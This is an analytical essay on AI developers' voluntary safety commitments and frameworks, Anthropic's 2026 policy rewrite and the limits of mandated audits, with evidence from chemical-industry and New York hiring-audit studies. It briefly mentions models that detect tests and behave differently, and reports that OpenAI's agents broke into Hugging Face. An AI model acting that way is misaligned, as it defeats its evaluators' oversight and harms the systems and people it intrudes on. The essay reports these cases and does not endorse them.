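Suppose two companies can each adopt a precaution that costs the adopter 3 and benefits each company by 2. The benefit might be a lower chance of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry.

| | Company 2 adopts | Company 2 does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 adopts | Each gains 1 | Company 1 loses 1, Company 2 gains 2 |
| Company 1 does not adopt | Company 1 gains 2, Company 2 loses 1 | Each gains 0 |

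If both companies adopt the precaution, each gains 2 from its own and 2 from the other's but loses 3 by adopting, for a net gain of 1. But Company 1 does better by not adopting, whatever Company 2 does. If Company 2 adopts, Company 1 gets 2 without the precaution and 1 with it. If Company 2 does not, Company 1 gets 0 without it and loses 1 with it. Company 2 faces the same choice, so neither adopts, although both would be better off if both did.

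A company is better off by 1 if it does not adopt the precaution, because adopting it costs 3 and brings the company a benefit of only 2. Any incentive worth more than 1 would reverse this, such as a contract that only careful companies can win or a penalty for going without the precaution. A version of the precaution that costs less than 2 would also reverse it.

The companies can also make their promises conditional. If each can credibly say "I will adopt if you do" and check that the other has done so, they are choosing between gaining 1 each and gaining nothing. Repeating the decision every year can have a similar effect if each company adopts until the other stops, after which neither adopts again. A company that stops gets 2 that year and nothing afterwards, while one that carries on gets 1 every year. Carrying on is worthwhile if the company values each year's gain at least half as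 much as the previous year's. It is no longer worthwhile if the company can cheat in secret, or expects a lead this year to settle the competition for good.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players together had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When the players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. AI developers are in much the same position, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

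### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

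In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covered all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

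| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The table omits Adobe because the paper lists its score as 37%, but the paper's group averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

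The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored highest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of the difference existed before anyone signed, and the commitments may have had little effect.

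Scores varied even more by commitment. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but this was inflated because companies that made no audio or image models met those indicators automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still good. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. This is surprising because such rewards work better when more people know about them.

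Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is too high, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, which limits the average to 20.8%. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

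The scores measure public disclosure, so an average of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company could keep a promise without getting the point, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has a decent reason not to describe it in detail. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

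The lack of disclosure is itself a problem, because a conditional promise like the one in the two-company example works only if each company can see what the other does. After 17 months, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories protected their model weights, and competitors probably could not either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence and include a public progress report, for example after six months.

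### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks are longer and more specific than the White House commitments, so they should be easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

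Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies, for instance, did not describe a dedicated executive risk officer, a post that other industries have had for years. The gap was narrower in risk analysis, where the best practices combined would score 39% and the median was 17%, probably because some of the methods do not exist yet.

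The weakest parts of the commitments are the ones that would decide whether a company pauses development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and they often didn't make clear who had the final say. Several companies judged their risks relative to competitors' risks, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

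SaferAI, the organisation behind the evaluation, adapted the criteria from a framework that its own staff helped write. A company may also do more than it promises in its documents, and low scores are to be expected in a field this young. The scores are therefore weak evidence that any particular company is careless. They are much better evidence of how far the documents bind companies, because a company that promised only to consider a pause can release a model without breaking that promise.

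### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first and highest-scoring of these frameworks, made one of the industry's strongest promises. In the version in force until February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security against theft.

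Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through a series of footnotes in their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

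On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy. The main changes were:

| | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not train or deploy, subject to the exception | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
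| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A strong argument for safety, recommended for the whole industry, once AI could double the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. One case it covers is a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of such a model, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat. For the industry,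 it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such a team could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security strong enough to resist most state-backed hackers. The recommendations that go beyond Anthropic's own plans are roughly the measures it believes safety requires but will not promise to take alone.

Anthropic still commits to delays in two cases. If it has, or will very soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Separately, when a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost,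 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The second commitment, the conditional promise from the two-company example, has the same weakness. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one company paused while others carried on, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on leading models.

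In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could help, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but few people are persuaded when it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. It also found that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the later requirements looked impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

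Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements in that time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The requirements were meant to make Anthropic act when a model crossed a threshold, but, as Williams and Freund explain, the prospect of a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that one had.

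### What critics and defenders say

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change mainly as a matter of trust. In a second post, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Defenders can point to the exception in the footnotes, but few readers seem to have given it much weight. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, for example, describes the old rule as a binary trigger for stopping training. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

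Williams and Freund at first disliked the change to Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and omits information a safety researcher would need. They add that if the central problem is collective action, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should campaign harder for regulation.

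In Anthropic's defence, they think dropping the promise openly was better than the realistic alternatives. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Anthropic also kept its existing protections, and its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise learn very little about.

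The disagreement is largely about what a lone pause would achieve. In the two-company example, a company that acts alone loses 1 and the other gains 2, so together they are better off than if neither had acted. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that acting alone could make everyone less safe. This may be true if a careless developer would take the lead and Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier does a lot of good. But according to the new policy, the situation it describes has not yet arisen, so the claim is a forecast, and Anthropic benefits if people believe it. Williams and Freund think that a pause might have spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects that, with the evidence still ambiguous, most people would have seen it as crying wolf.

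Anthropic's earlier record is better than this episode alone suggests. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported a few failures to meet its exact terms, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. These lapses were small, though the company was reporting on itself. It is less reassuring that in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, and Karnofsky thinks that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available, but the company still narrowed a requirement at about the time it had to meet it.

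Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July 2026. One clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Another allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes seem harmless or helpful, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's permission to make them, just as it did not for the February rewrite.

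The accountability test in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) requires that outsiders can observe a company's conduct, and that a competent body can make the company justify itself and can impose consequences. The new risk reports make Anthropic's conduct easier to observe, and outside reviewers can criticise its reasoning in public. But the policy gives no outsider the power to penalise the company or stop a release.

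### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", endorsed the proposal without committing to it.

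When one company's safety promise depends on what another company does, embedded evaluators could provide the information needed to check whether the condition is met. If both companies trust the evaluators working inside each of them, neither has to rely on the other's press releases. Much depends on the evaluators' terms, including which models they may examine, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them.

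On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026) reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* that it is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

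In early October the accord was about a week old and the pledges less than a month old, so there was hardly any record to judge. The first useful evidence would be the names of the evaluators and auditors and the terms on which they work. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including an outside auditor, but the public would be no better informed if the auditor's findings stayed confidential.

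### A longer record from the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tried voluntary safety commitments for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. Members had to take part, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that implemented it poorly.

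King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare factories owned by members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with those of other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster, and members seemed to improve more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. A company could benefit from the reputation that came with membership while leaving most of the work to others. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

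The study could not show what members would have done without the programme, because companies were not assigned to it at random. If Responsible Care also pushed non-members to improve, the comparison would understate its benefits, and emissions are a poor measure of whether members prevented explosions. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat signing a commitment as evidence of better conduct. In the White House study, members of the industry body scored higher than other companies on disclosure, but a chemical company might also have scored well on the material it published. Researchers could test Responsible Care because the law required large factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable public record of the harm that each company causes or narrowly avoids.

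### What voluntary practice has achieved

Voluntary commitments have nevertheless changed how some companies work. Karnofsky believes that without something very like its safety policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers prioritized filters to block such requests partly because the policy required them. Making the filters work in the company's products took cooperation from teams with other priorities. Staff also had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide whom to exempt. A written goal, with an official responsible for it, kept this work going.

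He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The same policy led the security team to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which slow the theft of very large files. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from routine security. A voluntary rule can therefore have side effects, even though the company that wrote it can change it.

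Other companies copied the approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some developers built comparable filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since drawn on these frameworks in rules that require frontier developers to publish or supply their own. By then companies had shown that they could write such frameworks, and legislators had examples to improve on.

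Company safety policies were partly intended as a testing ground for regulation. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, argued that if political support for safety turned out to be strong, legislators could treat existing practice as a minimum, and if it was weak, the policies might be the best protection available. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by another early advocate, was more explicit about the policies' limits. It argued that preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk, partly because they made a pause more likely if safeguards were not ready in time, but that they were not a substitute for regulation.

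The February rewrite removed much of that second benefit. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter who had written in support of such policies says people should now have less confidence in them, because the case for them always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. The laws that borrowed from the frameworks partly meet that condition, and they also cover large developers that would never have volunteered.

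## Why might a practice that works voluntarily fail as a mandate?

A practice can change a good deal when a legislature turns it into a legal duty, even if its name stays the same.

Dangerous-capability testing before release, for example, is a kind of research when done inside a frontier developer. A team wants to know whether a new model could do things like break into a company's network by itself or help a novice make a pathogen. The team invents tasks, drops those that prove uninformative, and writes frank notes about results it cannot explain. It may invite a few outside specialists to try things it has not thought of.

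Now suppose a law forbids companies to release a large model until they have tested it for dangerous capabilities and filed the results with a regulator. Companies that never wanted to test must now do so. Inspectors must be able to tell whether a test took place, and frank notes could become evidence in court. The requirement may still make the public much safer, but a government that expects it to work as the research did will probably be disappointed, because good drafting can only partly remove these problems.

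Much of the evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from the software that employers in New York City use to choose between job applicants.

### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

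For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

We can't conclude from these figures that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might not have heard of the law. It might believe that its tool falls outside the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have kept its audit private, sent its notices by email, or put the documents where the students missed them. Only some of these are breaches. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

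Much of the difficulty comes from how the law defines a hiring tool. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

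A longer search found more audits but not many more employers. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and knew of no enforcement action by the city.

The city agency in charge mostly waited for complaints, even though applicants had no way of knowing whether the law covered the tool that had rejected them. The New York State Comptroller examined the agency's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed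 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the city has since given it more resources. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. It lists Local Law 144 among the laws the agency enforces. But the agency's record settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash in September 2026, was about workers' pay.

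### Volunteers are not typical

The companies that already test their models for dangerous capabilities tend to be those that find it easiest or care about it most. They employ biologists and security specialists, and their customers may ask for the results. A legislator who studies their experience sees testing under unusually good conditions. Consistent with this, the first companies to sign the White House commitments met more of them than those that signed later.

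Better evidence comes from energy policy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined 111 randomised trials of a programme that sent American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Each trial was sound, but the places that joined early were unusually well suited to the programme.

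The same thing could happen with capability testing. Suppose ten developers each release the same number of dangerous models. Three test voluntarily and catch 80% of their dangerous models, while the other seven don't test at all, so testing catches 24% across the industry. A mandate then makes the seven hire contractors, who catch 40% of those developers' dangerous models, and the industry-wide rate rises to 52%. This is well below the 80% that legislators may have hoped for, but more than twice the earlier rate.

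A mandate is therefore less effective than the early results suggest, because those results come from companies that volunteered. But a mandate also covers reluctant companies that would not have adopted the practice on their own, so more of its effect is additional. California's legislature had such companies in mind when it passed its AI law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, quotes the legislature's finding that leading developers had made safety frameworks a best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

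A government can measure the gap by piloting the duty with companies that did not volunteer. It can also narrow the gap by paying for a shared testing facility. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI needed "substantial engineering work" to strengthen security for testing and training its models, and a developer with 40 employees could hardly do the same.

### Inspectors need something to count

A researcher can decide that a model is worrying because it gave three oddly good answers about growing viruses, but an inspector needs a standard she can apply from outside. If a model fails under the statute only when it answers more than 60% of a fixed set of questions correctly, the model that worried the researcher may score 58% and pass.

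New York's audit rules for hiring tools show how much a countable measure can miss. Some tools score applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these tools, auditors compare the proportion of each group that scores above the median, and equal proportions give an impact ratio of 1. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if men have 18 of the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20 people, it will interview 18 men and two women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits under the law, but readers can check their objection without trusting them.

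The rules specified the measure exactly but left much else open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors could decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let auditors use artificial "test data" when there was too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports did so, and that some of these gave imaginary applicants random scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

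Missing information could also change the results. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that, in the earlier example with an impact ratio of 0.8, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.67 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 120 women selected) and rise to 1 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

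Most of the problems they found broke no rules, so stricter enforcement would not have removed them. A law on capability testing could do better by requiring developers to test the version they intend to release, with the tools users will have. It could also make them report both the score and what the test cannot detect. For judgements that no score captures, it could require developers to defend their reasoning to the regulator's specialists.

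Even a crude legal measure has some value because it lets outsiders compare companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Without a common measure, a hospital choosing between two models cannot easily tell which developer tested more carefully.

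### Honest records can become evidence

A laboratory learns most from its tests when staff write down what worries them. Once the law requires the tests, the same notes may help a regulator prove a breach or a victim win a lawsuit. Staff may then write less, or the laboratory may avoid tests that could reveal problems.

Local Law 144 gives employers a clear reason to hide results. Publishing an audit with a low impact ratio satisfies the city but may draw the attention of the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, or of a rejected applicant's lawyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a ratio of 0.6 adds a 10% chance of losing a $10 million case, an expected cost of $1 million. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single one. If the employer has a 5% chance of having to pay that, withholding the audit has an expected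 cost of only about $27,000.

Some employers seem to have withheld audits. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors in a companion study described clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. In the audits they collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

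The later collection looks less one-sided. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, not individual ratios, so it is not directly comparable, but it shows that many employers published unfavourable results. Neither study can show how many employers hid unfavourable results.

In February 2026, a cautious risk rating may have created legal trouble for OpenAI. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, saying that the company's own framework required extra safeguards at that rating and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework,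 but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence before applying the rating, the group would have had less to complain about. Other developers may therefore conclude that it is legally safer to delay rating a model as "High" risk.

Legislators can change this incentive by making concealment worse for developers than disclosure. Since 1995, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A law on capability testing could do the same and let developers file sensitive details confidentially, with a public summary. But reporting a dangerous capability should not protect a developer from all liability, because the developer could then file the report, release the model anyway and leave the victims to bear the loss.

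Honest records are also risky without a mandate, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the results of voluntary tests. A company that fears this can lawfully choose not to test, unless a statute requires it to.

### The minimum becomes the target

A team that tests a model for compliance can stop once it has satisfied the statute, even though research on the model's dangers has no natural end. A finance director may also find it harder to justify paying for more than the law requires. If the law lists only biological and cyber risks, the team that studies manipulation may lose its budget.

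The New York audits are consistent with this worry. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly all covered only the race and sex categories the law required, although age and disability discrimination in hiring is a long-standing concern. Many employers might have audited nothing without the law, so this does not prove that it held them back. Some may not have met even the minimum, since the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

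Companies do not always stop at the legal limit, however. In *Enforcement and Over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that when regulators enforced water pollution limits more strictly, many American pulp and paper mills that were already within their limits cut their pollution further. Because discharges vary, a mill that fears a fine has reason to keep a safety margin. An AI developer whose model scored just under a legal threshold might also seek a wider margin if it believed the regulator would enforce the threshold.

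The effect of a mandate depends heavily on where legislators set the minimum. A law based on typical practice in the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed would require far less than one based on the best existing practice for each criterion. Each requirement in the stricter law would still be something that at least one company had already promised. The law could also require developers to look for risks it does not list, so that a fixed list does not give them a reason to stop adding new ones. Several developers added sections on manipulation and other new risks to their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

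### Laws change more slowly than tests

A research team can drop a test as soon as it stops being useful, but putting one into law can take more than a year. Local Law 144 passed in late 2021 and took effect in July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two delays. Frontier developers would release several new models in that time. A test that legislators chose at the start might be too easy for the models by the time the law took effect, like the quick biology tests that Anthropic says can no longer rule out a serious risk.

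Some tests may also stop working, for example when a model detects a test and behaves differently. Rost notes that access to the model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. If the law still names the old test, a developer must keep running it and can cite a pass as evidence of safety. Gerchick and colleagues found this kind of false assurance in New York, where one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

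A method written into a statute can stay there for a very long time. US drug law specified animal tests before human trials until December 2022, when Congress rewrote the provision to allow alternatives such as cell-based tests and computer models.

The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency set the method, which it can update every year. Under US regulation of AI medical devices, manufacturers can also agree a plan for future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so that a device can change after approval. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's plan for replacing its tests. Rost rates accountability in the FDA's system as strong, which is some evidence that compulsory review before release can work. But this is one analyst's judgement, and most of the devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess.

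Flexibility has its own risks, because an agency that can change a test without a vote can weaken it as well as strengthen it. Revisions also do not always improve a test. New York replaced a measure that compared groups' average scores with the one based on the median, and Filippi and colleagues think that neither works.

A mandate can also speed up the science of testing, because companies that must test will pay for testing. New York's law created business for at least 11 auditors. But many of their audits were poor, which suggests that a government has to fund research into testing methods as well as create demand for them.

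### When evaluators have legal powers

When a developer invites specialists to test a model, the engineers on both sides can talk directly. If the specialists can report a breach to a regulator, the developer has good reason to pass every question through its lawyers. The specialists may then get accurate answers to their questions but never hear about a strange result that an engineer would have mentioned in conversation.

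Law firms already give this kind of advice about hiring tools. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits through outside lawyers. Legal privilege can keep such a review from regulators and plaintiffs. WilmerHale advises companies to decide in advance who will respond if the city agency calls and which records to keep. This advice is ordinary and lawful, and it may help a company find and fix its mistakes, but it also leaves outsiders with a more carefully managed account.

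For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that, to keep findings confidential, lawyers often told breach investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted their contact with the client's own security staff. Much of the lawyers' fear was about private lawsuits, so a frontier developer could do the same even without a testing mandate.

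Friendly relations can also make an evaluator less useful. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access and fees has a reason to be agreeable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

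A mandate for capability testing could use this design to give evaluators a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad report. The right has to bind whoever holds the information. Local Law 144 placed its duties on employers, most of whom lease their tools. The companies that built the tools kept the training data and inner workings, so an employer's auditor typically could not see them.

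The law could preserve some of the informal exchange by separating evaluation from punishment. Evaluators could discuss most technical findings freely with the developer and refer to enforcement staff only certain matters, such as refusing access or concealing a severe risk. Engineers would still be somewhat careful, but they would know which conversations could lead to a penalty.

### Did California's law make frameworks vaguer?

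California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for violating a company's own safety framework, which gives developers a reason to word their frameworks carefully. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company could respond by promising less, or by writing more precisely so that it knows when it is complying.

*Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks and records whether they explained their changes. These are some of its examples of weaker wording:

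| Developer | Change | Explained? | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models derived from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures | No | Before |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Yes | Before |
| xAI, August 2025 | It replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards to test them | No | Before |
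| Anthropic, February 2026 | It removed its promise to pause alone | Yes | After |

In another example, a promise that red teaming "will" update a safety case became a statement that the developer "may" update it if necessary.

These examples do not show that the law made frameworks vaguer. The law took effect in January 2026, after three of the four changes in the table. The legislature was already debating the bill when xAI revised its framework, so xAI could have had it in mind, but that is speculation. Anthropic made its change after the law took effect but gave other reasons. The study uses these examples to illustrate how it classifies changes, so they also cannot show how common weakening was or whether other wording became firmer.

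The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to what one would expect from an enforceable framework. In the model's safety report, OpenAI interpreted the ambiguous passage to mean that high cyber capability does not by itself trigger the extra safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards. A company that has been through this may well write its next framework more clearly, but it is uncertain whether it will also promise less.

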